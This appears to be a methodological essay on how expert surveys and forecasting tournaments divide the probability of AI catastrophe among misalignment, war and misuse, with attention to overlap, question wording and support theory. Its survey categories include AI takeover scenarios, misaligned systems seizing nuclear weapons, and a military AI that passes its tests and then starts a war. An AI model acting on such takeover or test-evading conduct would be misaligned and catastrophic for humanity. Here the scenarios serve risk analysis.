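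In 2023 AI Impacts expanded the survey to six venues and received 2,778 responses, about 15% of the people it contacted. It also added a third version of the direct question, which was the same as the version about AI advances but limited to the next 100 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes both rounds.

AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The probabilities here come from news reports because the paper itself could not be found. According to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies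 now publish less at the venues the sample came from.

| Survey | Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Future AI advances | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2022 | Human inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| 2023 | Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | Human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2023 | Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
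| 2024 | Future AI advances | not reported | 10% | 18.3% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. For 2024, Portfolio also reports a mean of 18.2% for all three versions combined, based on 1,489 answers. A Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the same number of answers, a mean of 18% and a median of 10%. Neither report has a separate figure for the control question.

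### Which catastrophes respondents may have counted

The question about AI advances is broad enough to include a takeover by misaligned systems, a pandemic that terrorists engineer with AI's help, and the wartime deployment described at the start. But it has no rule for deciding when a catastrophe counts as caused by AI. If AI weakens nuclear deterrence and a war then destroys civilisation, one respondent may blame AI while another blames the governments that fought. The question about control is narrower, because a dictator whose AI system obeys every order has not lost control of it, but the wartime deployment would count under both questions.

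AI Impacts acknowledges part of this problem in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. It says it is unclear how much probability respondents assigned to literal extinction rather than to disempowerment or other very bad outcomes, and that the word "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments.

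Other answers in the surveys show that many researchers worry about misuse. In 2023, 73% said that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Portfolio reports a figure of about 70% for the 2024 survey, compared with 46% for a powerful AI system with badly set goals. Respondents could be concerned about a scenario because it seems likely or because it would be very bad, so these percentages can't be used to divide the total among causes. They also don't show whether respondents who worried about engineered viruses included them in the probability of extinction, or considered that a misaligned system might help make them.

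The survey's design allows a partial test. About half of the 2023 respondents rated a list of worrying scenarios, including misuse, before reaching the direct question about extinction near the end. If they gave higher totals than the other respondents, that would suggest that people don't think of misuse unless someone mentions it. But higher totals wouldn't show that respondents had considered interactions, since they could add misuse as a separate danger without considering how it might make misalignment worse.

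### A part that seems likelier than the whole

A catastrophe caused by people's inability to control future AI systems would seem to be caused by future AI advances too, because the systems wouldn't exist without those advances. The narrower event should therefore be no more likely than the broader one. If everyone's beliefs were consistent with this, neither the median nor the mean could be higher for the control question than for the broader question in the same population. In both surveys that have separate figures, the median and the mean were higher for the control question.

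The answers could still be consistent if respondents interpreted the questions differently. Suppose a researcher thinks people will lose control of AI in 40% of futures, and that a quarter of those end in extinction or disempowerment. The correct answer to the control question is 10%. But the question begins with "human inability to control", so a hurried reader might take that inability as given and answer 25%, the probability of catastrophe once control has failed. That conditional probability can easily exceed the total probability of catastrophe. Some respondents may also have blamed a loss of control on careless people, and so left it out of their answer about AI advances. AI Impacts had people think aloud while answering draft questions, which may have caught some of these misreadings, but not necessarily all.

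In the *FAQ*, AI Impacts itself relies on the questions being nested. It argues that if some respondents put the risk from a specific version of the problem at 5% or more, the group must put the general risk at 5% or more. By the same reasoning, a median of 10% on the control question would imply a general risk of at least 10%, double the median that researchers gave when asked about it directly. The inference is valid, but here it shows that the group's answers are inconsistent.

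### Chance, different respondents or different wording

The medians make the gap look larger than it is. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. In 2023, 51.4% of respondents to the control question gave a probability of at least 10%, just enough to put the median at 10%. For the other two versions, the share was between 41% and 50%. The means differ less. The control question's mean was about a fifth higher in 2023 and a third higher in 2022.

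Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the 2023 gap. The means differed by 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 gap was larger, at 4.8 points, but the groups were much smaller and the standard error was about 2.7 points, so on its own that gap could fairly easily be due to chance.

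It is also unlikely that the people who answered the control question were more worried to begin with, since AI Impacts assigned the versions at random. Differences between respondents matter much more when comparing separate surveys. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard University audience that answered, before a talk, an adapted version of the question about AI advances. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, the survey came more than two years later, and the organisers added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space. Any of these could account for part of the difference.

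The wording of a question can also change the answers considerably. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the equivalent date for every occupation was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, Grace and colleagues expected the dates to be close, and they don't know what explains the gap of about 70 years. They also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the question included examples of unlikely events, such as a person's chance of dying from lightning. AI Impacts calls that result extreme and notes that nobody seems to have replicated it.

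In 2023, the same people answered two questions about how likely a catastrophe was. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 9.0%, assuming that machines eventually surpass people at every task. The mean probability of extinction or disempowerment from AI advances was 16.2%, without that assumption. The second outcome is hardly broader than the first, and the assumption should, if anything, make catastrophe more likely. But in the first question catastrophe was one of five outcomes, and each point given to it had to come from another, while in the second it was the only outcome to estimate.

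Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because of the wording. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions are written from the perspective of people who already fear an existential catastrophe. AI Impacts has addressed a related concern about who responded, noting that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few people can have left in protest. But Dietterich's objection is that the wording can influence the people who do respond, and the difference between 9.0% and 16.2% gives this some support.

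### Why a described cause can seem likelier

Adding a deadline to the question about AI advances lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4%, as expected for a narrower event. Adding a loss of control also narrowed the event but raised the mean. Unlike a deadline, a loss of control explains how a catastrophe could happen, which gives people a new reason to expect one.

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on how people judge causes that a list leaves out. They gave students a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system can fail, for a car that won't start. The students estimated how many of every 100 such failures had each cause. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches (the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. Two other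 groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed.

| Tree | Named branches | Answer for "all other problems" | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All six | 7.8% | not applicable |
| Shorter | Battery, fuel, engine | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Shorter | Starting, ignition, vandalism | 22.7% | 61.1% |

The last column adds the full-tree estimates for the missing branches to the original 7.8%. People who saw the shorter trees should have assigned all of this to "all other problems", but they assigned only about a third of it there and gave the rest to the causes listed. Professional mechanics made the same mistake. In another version of the experiment, when one branch was split into two, people rated its causes as more important in total.

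Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. People judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can bring different amounts of evidence to mind. Write *s*(A) for the support that a person finds for description A. The judged probability of A, when B is the only alternative, is

P(A) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

If A covers two possibilities that can't both happen, A₁ and A₂, then naming them separately gives at least as much support:

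*s*(A) ≤ *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂).

Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students for the probability that a death in the United States had various causes. The mean answer for natural causes was 58%. When students judged those causes separately, the mean answers were 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%. The mean answer for unnatural causes as a whole was 32%, but the separate answers were 32% for accidents alone, 10% for homicide and 11% for other unnatural causes, or 53% in total.

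People can even judge an event to be less likely than one specific way it could happen. In a 1983 experiment, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some students for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that year in which more than 1,000 people would drown. They asked others for the probability of an earthquake in California causing a flood of that size. The average answers were 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for a flood caused by the earthquake. Apparently, many people in the first group did not think of an earthquake.

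The researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys may have done something similar. Suppose the phrase "future AI advances" brings to mind one unit of support for a catastrophe and 19 against, which gives an answer of 5%. If "human inability to control" makes a respondent think of a particular way to lose everything, the balance might shift to two units for and 18 against, which gives 10%. This explanation fits both the random assignment and the effect of the deadline, but they don't prove it, because a respondent who took the loss of control as given would produce the same pattern. AI Impacts could separate the explanations by asking separately for the probability of losing control and the probability of catastrophe if that happens.

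Support theory also doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth. In the fault-tree experiment, people who saw the shorter trees overlooked ordinary causes such as a faulty battery, so the fuller description was probably more accurate. By analogy, the 5% for AI advances could be too low and the 10% for loss of control about right. But people can also overestimate the probability of a vivid scenario, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check the answers against.

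### When routes are judged separately and then added

If researchers judged misalignment, misuse and war in separate questions, they would think of reasons to worry about each one, and their answers could add up to more than a total they gave directly. This can happen even when nobody double-counts a catastrophe or considers how the routes affect one another. In Tversky and Koehler's experiment, separate estimates for specific causes of death added up to 1.26 times the estimate for natural causes as a whole and 1.66 times the estimate for unnatural causes as a whole. If the same ratios applied to AI, a group that gave a direct total of 10% would give separate estimates adding up to between 12.6% and 16.6%.

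Those ratios come from students judging everyday causes of death, so they only illustrate how large the effect might be. Its direction isn't certain either. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that naming unusual examples can lower probability estimates. People thought death from disease less likely when asked about a few uncommon diseases along with "any other disease" than when asked about disease alone. Naming several far-fetched AI scenarios in a survey might lower estimates in the same way.

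The tendency for separate questions to raise the sum makes it harder to find out whether an estimate includes interactions. Suppose the true total is 14%, of which four percentage points come from catastrophes that need both a war and a misaligned system. A researcher who never considered such combinations might give a direct total of 10%. Separate questions about each route might then raise the sum to 14%. This sum would be right only because the exaggeration happened to cancel the omission. Adding the missing interactions to it would make it too high.

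Splitting a catastrophe into premises that must all hold tends to lower the estimate, as it did in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, because each extra premise multiplies the result by another probability, whereas listing extra routes to catastrophe adds probability.

*Existential risk from AI survey results* reports a 2021 survey of people who work on long-term AI risk. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote to about 117 people and received 44 responses. One question was about existential risk from "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the other was about existential risk from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Adding the answers wouldn't give a total, because a disaster caused by a misaligned system that more research would have fixed would be counted twice. The questions also differ in kind, since too little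 research is an underlying cause of the sort of failure the second question describes.

Bensinger's survey may be another case in which a part seemed likelier than the whole. A comment on the results notes that earlier anonymous surveys of somewhat similar groups had produced notably lower estimates. One of these, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), found a median estimate of 10% for existential catastrophe due to AI, without restricting the cause. This broader question should have produced a higher figure than Bensinger's. But respondents here weren't randomly assigned to the two questions. Bensinger suggested that some of his respondents might have been influenced by an online discussion of the survey, or by knowing that he thought the risk was high. The description of the cause may also have contributed, but these effects can't be separated by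 comparing the two surveys.

### Recent surveys of separate risks

Separate estimates can reveal little about a total. In a late 2025 survey reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. They judged that 18 of the risks each have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if current practices continue. The examples of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, were far less severe than an existential catastrophe.

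The experts' probabilities for the 18 risks could add up to more than 100% and still be consistent, because the risks overlap. If each risk had a probability of exactly 10%, the sum would be 180%. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks were among the risks that the experts expected to cause the most severe harm. An AI-assisted biological attack could involve all three if competition led a company to release a dangerous system too soon. With each risk at 10%, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if they always occurred together. The experts may also have found each risk more plausible because it had its own question, so even these totals could be too high.

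Estimates of a total and one of its parts are easier to interpret when the same people give both. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this size by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. The AI-related estimate is lower than the estimate for all causes, as it should be. People who see both questions can notice when their answers conflict, but each respondent to the AI Impacts surveys saw only one version.

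The panel's written explanations also show that forecasters disagreed about what to include in the part of the total attributed to AI. Those who attributed more to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others considered the main non-AI dangers substantial risks in their own right. One forecaster could therefore count a nuclear war in which AI played a minor role as an AI catastrophe while another did not, even if they agreed on how likely the war was and how it would start.

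Other surveys ask which danger is greatest. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years. Another 28.2% chose economic and political effects such as the concentration of power, and fewer chose misalignment. These percentages count researchers and don't measure how likely each danger is. If every researcher put the risk from misuse at 5% and from misalignment at 4%, all of them would choose misuse, and misalignment would get 0% even though they thought it almost as likely. A researcher who expects a misaligned system to exploit a terrorist's biological weapon would also have to put that catastrophe under one heading.

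## How did researchers divide the risk among misalignment, war and misuse?

In August 2020, Clarke and colleagues asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to give the probability of several scenarios that could have led to it. Respondents gave about half of the probability to misalignment and divided the rest among war, misuse and scenarios not on the list. This method avoids counting a catastrophe twice, because multiplying each share by the total probability of catastrophe gives estimates that add up to that total. But the shares give very little information about how the routes affect one another.

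### The five scenarios

Clarke and colleagues wrote to 135 researchers and received 75 responses. They chose the five scenarios that had been most prominent in earlier discussions.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and the future contains very little of what people value |
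| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and the systems fail catastrophically once they are capable enough |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future |
| War | A war between humans, made worse by AI, causes a catastrophe that would not have happened without AI; the immediate cause is deliberate human action |
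| Misuse | One or more people or groups cause the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI |

The first three scenarios all involve misalignment, and their names come from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

The definition of a catastrophe due to AI was very broad. According to a comment by one of the organisers on *existential risk from ai survey results*, it meant any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes catastrophes that AI causes directly, those that would not have happened without it, and futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

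### An even split that few individuals believed in

The median probability for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the mean was between 15% and 18%. "Other scenarios" had a median of 20% and a mean of 25%. The median respondent gave 50% to the three misalignment scenarios together.

The six medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%. As with the 2016 AI Impacts survey, medians can add up to less than 100% even when each respondent's answers add up to 100%. If three respondents each gave 80% to a different one of three scenarios and 10% to each of the other two, the median for every scenario would be 10%, and the medians would add up to only 30%. For the same reason, the 50% for misalignment is higher than the sum of the three separate medians, which is at most 37.5%.

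Means add up to 100% if every respondent answers every part and their answers total exactly 100%. Clarke and colleagues don't mention requiring this in their summary of the results. The means they report add up to slightly more than 100%, although rounding could just about explain the excess. They also asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the means for different scenarios may come from different people. An analyst who wants shares of a whole may therefore need to scale the means down slightly.

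Respondents as a group favored no particular scenario, as Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* notes, but most individuals had strong preferences. At least two scenarios were given 10% or less by 89% of respondents, and 64% gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Yet respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (chosen at random) to 6 (completely certain).

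The survey's list of scenarios may have affected the split. Someone with no opinion might give each of the six options about 17%, which is close to the means for the named scenarios. Three of the six options were misalignment scenarios, so the same person would give misalignment 50% in total, exactly the median. In the fault-tree experiment described earlier, people gave a cause more weight when the researchers split it into two branches. If Clarke and colleagues had offered one misalignment scenario and three kinds of war, the shares might have been quite different. Respondents disagreed too much for most of them to have simply divided the probability equally, but the list could still have had a smaller effect on their answers.

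The estimates also depend on who was surveyed. Astral Codex Ten reports that people working on policy were more concerned about war and misuse, while technical researchers were more concerned about misalignment. The more concerned group gave a scenario roughly 15%, compared with 10% from the other group.

### Where a compound catastrophe lands

The definition of misuse excludes catastrophes caused by misuse in a war that would not have occurred without developments in AI. These catastrophes count as war.

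Suppose a breakthrough in AI convinces one country that its rival will soon be unbeatable, so it attacks first. The losing side uses an AI model to design a pathogen and releases it, and the pandemic destroys civilisation. This fits the definition of war, because AI led to the fighting and people released the pathogen deliberately. It is also an intentional misuse of AI, but the exception applies, so all of the probability counts as war.

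The respondent's answer then doesn't record the misuse, even though a safeguard that stopped AI models from helping to design pathogens would have prevented the catastrophe. Anyone who used the misuse share to judge that safeguard's value would leave this case out. The war share wouldn't fill the gap, because a respondent who gave war 15% might have been thinking of engineered pandemics, nuclear exchanges or both.

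If the war instead began over territory and would have happened without AI, the exception no longer applies, so the pandemic counts as both misuse and war. It still counts as war because AI made the war worse and the catastrophe would not have happened without AI. The definitions don't specify which category the respondent should choose. Misuse and misalignment overlap in a similar way. If someone deliberately builds a system with goals hostile to humanity and it takes over the world, the result fits both "Superintelligence" and misuse.

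The wartime deployment described in the first section would probably count as misalignment, because its immediate cause is a system seizing control, while the war scenario requires deliberate human action. The answer would then not reflect the war, even though the war was necessary for the catastrophe.

Clarke and colleagues knew about this problem. In reply to a comment, Schuett said the survey had several limitations, especially about whether the scenarios were mutually exclusive. He advised readers to treat the results only as an indication of which scenarios people find plausible.

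In 2023, a reader, Maxime Riché, used the survey's results to compare the importance of work on alignment and work on cooperation. Clarke doubted that the survey could support this comparison, partly because the scenarios overlap. He also expected that some kinds of cooperation would make both catastrophic misalignment and war less likely. Riché replied that the overlap between the misalignment scenarios and the other two did not seem very large. The survey can't settle the disagreement because it had no question about how often two scenarios would occur together.

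Clarke had earlier reported that respondents' answers for different scenarios were at most weakly correlated. But these correlations measure whether people who favour one scenario tend to favour another, not whether a war would make misalignment more dangerous. When answers must add up to 100%, giving more to one scenario means giving less to the others, which pushes the correlations below zero whatever people believe.

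### Catastrophes without advanced AI

The broad definition also made it unclear which catastrophes were due to AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the survey asked about a world where nobody has developed AGI by 2050 and a nuclear war destroys civilisation that year. If an aligned AGI would have prevented the war, humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by developing AI differently, so it seems to count as a catastrophe due to AI under this definition.

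In the discussion, Clarke and colleagues confirmed that they had meant to include such cases and that the instructions should have made this clear. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them. Schuett guessed that most participants had not thought of the issue and that it had probably not distorted the results much, though he said this was hard to know.

Another commenter objected to combining the dangers of too much AI and too little, since they call for opposite responses. The organisers replied that the survey was about what might go wrong, not about what to do. The combination still affects the shares. The survey's war scenario requires that developments in AI made the war worse, so the nuclear war in the example doesn't fit and would have to go under "other scenarios". A respondent who expected many catastrophes of this kind would therefore give war a low share and "other"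 a high one.

Samuel Martin had access to all of the written descriptions of the "other" answers. His *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* lists that they also included failures in automated infrastructure, a gradual erosion of values and institutions, and AI systems that cause unexpected harm while pursuing the goals people gave them. The last of these is close to part 1 of "What failure looks like", so some of the 25% may belong with misalignment.

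Martin grouped the catastrophes that don't involve an AI takeover by how they end. He kept war as a category and replaced misuse and "other" with decay, totalitarianism and futures that seem acceptable but fall far short of what was possible. A terrorist attack with an AI-designed weapon, which the survey counted as misuse, falls under decay in his grouping. Martin also estimated from the medians that war, misuse and "other" received around 40% of the probability. The share is 55% or more using the means, before any rescaling. The medians give a lower figure because they leave part of the total unassigned.

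### Turning the shares into route estimates

To turn a share into a route estimate, an analyst multiplies it by the total probability of a catastrophe due to AI:

P(catastrophe by a route) = P(catastrophe due to AI) × P(that route, given a catastrophe due to AI).

The survey also asked for the total, and the median answer was 10% and the mean was 23%. The table uses 15%, the bottom of the reported range, for each named scenario and 25% for "other", so that the shares add up to 100%.

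| Route | Share | With a total of 10% | With a total of 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (three scenarios) | 45% | 4.5% | 10.35% |
| War | 15% | 1.5% | 3.45% |
| Misuse | 15% | 1.5% | 3.45% |
| Other | 25% | 2.5% | 5.75% |
| **Sum** | 100% | 10% | 23% |

Each catastrophe is assigned to one route, so the estimates add up to the total whether or not the routes are independent. This holds only if respondents used the shares that way and the total and the shares cover the same set of catastrophes. The totals in the table have no deadline. The median for the next 50 years was 5%, and the same shares might not apply to that period, since misuse may become dangerous before AI systems are capable enough to take over.

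Multiplying the average total risk by the average share introduces a further error. Suppose one respondent puts the total at 40% and gives misalignment an 80% share, while another puts the total at 2% and gives misalignment 20%. Their estimates for misalignment are then 32% and 0.4%, with a mean of 16.2%. Multiplying the mean total of 21% by the mean share of 50% gives only 10.5%, because the mean share weights both people equally even though the first person's total is 20 times larger. The actual totals ranged from 0.1% to 100%, according to Astral Codex Ten, so this error could be large. Analysts could avoid it by multiplying each respondent's total by that person's own shares and then averaging the results.

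Even with that correction, the route estimates would contain no interaction term, so the same shares would be consistent with different benefits from preventing war. In the column with a total of 10%, suppose a third of the misalignment catastrophes would not have happened without a war. Preventing every war would then lower the total by 3 points, 1.5 from war and 1.5 from misalignment. If none of the misalignment catastrophes depended on a war, the total would fall by at most 1.5 points. The reduction could be smaller because a world that escaped a war might later lose control of its AI systems.

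The order of events may also explain a change in respondents' views. Since their first year in the field, 69% had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario. Clarke and colleagues suggest that they may have come to think other scenarios were more likely to happen first. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that they found a superintelligent system less dangerous.

### Has anyone repeated the exercise?

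No later survey seems to have asked experts to divide the probability of an AI catastrophe among misalignment, war and misuse. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists only one other survey of safety and governance specialists, Bensinger's, which asked about two overlapping causes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still described a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

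*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in 2026. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%, but the question did not divide the total by cause or limit it to AI. Of the 59, 43 wanted more resources devoted to the risk of AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state, while opinion leaned slightly towards devoting fewer to the risk of takeover by misaligned AI.

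These preferences don't measure how respondents would divide the risk. A person may think misalignment is the most likely route to catastrophe and still want to spend the next dollar on something that receives less attention. One respondent said their answers focused mainly on which problems were most neglected.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives experts' probabilities for 24 risks. Every probability stayed above 5% even assuming practical safety measures. But the experts rated each risk separately, so their answers don't divide a total risk among misalignment, war and misuse.

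*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asks language models, instead of researchers, the AI Impacts question about future AI advances. Its supporting material defines categories that include malicious use, which covers deliberately spreading uncontrolled AI agents, and an AI race, which covers automated warfare in which accidents spiral out of control. If an army deliberately released such agents during a war and they escaped its control, the catastrophe could fit either category.

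## Do the parts add up to the total in forecasting tournaments?

Clarke and colleagues asked researchers to divide up a single total, so the parts should add up to it by design. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked separate questions about the total and each cause. Among the tournament's most experienced forecasters, the median forecasts for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to 7.98%, while the median forecast for the total was 9.05%. The gap of about one percentage point does not measure the risk of catastrophes in which several causes combine, although it may appear to.

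### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, 89 of them were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 80 were experts in various fields. They worked through four stages, first forecasting alone and then refining their forecasts in teams that wrote up the arguments on each side, but few people changed their minds.

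Forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast for each question and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer. They scored higher the more accurate those predictions were. Because this method rewards predicting other people's answers one question at a time, it gives participants no reason to check that their forecast for the total is consistent with their forecasts for the causes.

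In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar reports that participants with high reciprocal scores, which measure skill at predicting colleagues' forecasts, tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. It is unknown whether this skill carries over to predicting the rest of the century. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later covered 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. This gives little reason to prefer one group's long-range forecasts to the other's.

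The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of living humans within five years, and extinction as a world population below 5,000. Both definitions are based on deaths, so a permanent AI-enabled dictatorship that killed few people would meet neither, though it could well be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense.

### Events with two causes

The institute divided catastrophes by the technology or natural force that causes the deaths. Misalignment and misuse had no separate forecasts because both could fall under AI. War had no separate forecast either. The institute chose "incidents involving nuclear weapons" over "nuclear war" so that nuclear terrorism would count. A great-power war fought without nuclear weapons, pathogens or AI would not count under any cause.

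The tournament attributed deaths to nuclear weapons only if the weapons were the direct or proximate cause. A proximate cause had to pass a "but-for" test, meaning that the deaths would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without the substantial involvement of nuclear weapons within the previous year. A famine during a nuclear winter would therefore count. The weapons were not a proximate cause if their failure would not have made the event much less likely.

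The rule does not depend on who fires the weapons or why. Suppose an AI system seizes control of nuclear missiles and launches them, killing a fifth of humanity. The event counts under nuclear weapons because they killed those people. It also fits the question about AI, because AI caused the deaths. Adding the two forecasts therefore counts the event twice.

Participants clearly considered such events when they forecast the risk from AI. Their teams' written arguments, which Hadshar collects, include nuclear wars that begin because armed forces use AI in strategic planning, and pathogens that an AI system develops or releases. One team imagined a military computer virus, built to take over an enemy's control systems, that passes its tests and then starts a real nuclear war to prove itself. Another team thought the danger from less advanced systems came from "AI used in areas with existing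 catastrophic risks", meaning war, nuclear material and pathogens.

A but-for test applied to each cause counts a catastrophe twice if both causes were needed, but not at all if either would have been enough. For example, a nuclear winter and an AI-designed crop disease might each be enough to cause the same famine. Removing the nuclear weapons would not prevent the famine, so it would not count as a nuclear catastrophe. If the same test applied to AI, the famine would not count as an AI catastrophe either, though it would still count towards the total.

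Some of the teams' arguments describe interactions that lower a risk. One team expected states, criminals and protesters to attack advanced AI systems, which could slow the development of AGI or temporarily reverse it. Another thought that several nuclear powers would try to stop a hostile AGI while it was still gaining control of mines and chip factories. A third pointed out that AI might make a nuclear first strike harder as well as easier, and might help with vaccines as well as biological weapons. The forecasts may reflect these interactions, but the teams did not estimate the effect of any of them separately.

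### Adding up the forecasts

The main tournament had no questions about catastrophe or extinction from pathogens, because the institute's funders worried that public discussion of engineered pathogens could spread dangerous information. Most participants answered those questions in a single survey afterwards. Superforecasters' medians for 2100 are as follows.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
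|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| **Sum of the causes** | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| **Total forecast directly** | 9.05% | 1% |

The pathogen row adds the forecasts for engineered and natural pathogens, which for catastrophe are 0.8% and 1%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* notes that the question about other natural causes excluded natural pathogens, so they are not counted twice.

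In both columns the direct total is higher than the sum. If the four causes were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 7.8%, so accounting for chance overlap would widen the gap by only 0.2 percentage points. The gap is proportionally much larger for extinction, where the sum is less than half the total. Support theory predicts that the sum would be higher than the total, because people usually give more probability to causes they judge separately than to the whole.

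For extinction by 2050 the mismatch is greater still. The median forecasts for AI, nuclear weapons and other natural causes add up to 0.041%, but the median total is 0.3%, about seven times as high. Adding even the pathogen forecast for the whole period to 2100 would bring the sum to only 0.053%. It seems more likely that people are imprecise with probabilities this small than that the gap comes from causes the institute did not ask about, which would have to account for more than 80% of the extinction risk before 2050. Someone who carefully gives a few hundredths of a percent to AI may write a rounder number for extinction in general.

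Experts gave higher forecasts than superforecasters, with a median total of 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. AI experts gave a median of 12% for catastrophe from AI, and nuclear experts gave 8% for catastrophe from nuclear weapons. These add up to 20%, which leaves nothing for pathogens or natural disasters. The same groups' medians for extinction add up to 3.55%, well below the 6% total. Comparing the sums with the totals is less informative than for superforecasters, because the AI medians came from 30 AI experts, the nuclear medians came from 13 nuclear experts, and the totals came from a different group. The choice of experts matters little for nuclear catastrophe, where specialists in other fields also had a median of 8%, but it matters more for nuclear extinction, where their median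 was 0.19%, about a third of the nuclear experts' 0.55%.

### What the gap contains

At least four things can separate the direct total from the sum of the causes:

total − sum = causes not asked about − overlap + effect of using medians + inconsistency.

Only the overlap term concerns interaction, and it is subtracted. Suppose that half of the superforecasters' 2.13% for AI consists of disasters that also count under nuclear weapons or pathogens. The combined probability of the four causes is then about 6.9% instead of 7.98%, and the gap between it and the stated total grows from 1.1 percentage points to 2.1. There could therefore be a lot of overlap even when the gap is small, if the causes that the institute left out also added a lot of risk. The main tournament's extinction questions covered only the total, AI, nuclear weapons and other natural causes, so climate change and conventional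 war could contribute to the total without appearing in any part.

A causal link between two technologies may not change the gap. If a forecaster thinks AI will make nuclear war more likely, and so raises both the nuclear forecast and the total by one point, the gap stays the same. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the effect of transformative AI on nuclear risk among the questions that left its forecasters uncertain. Some of them may have included a large effect in the 4%, and others none.

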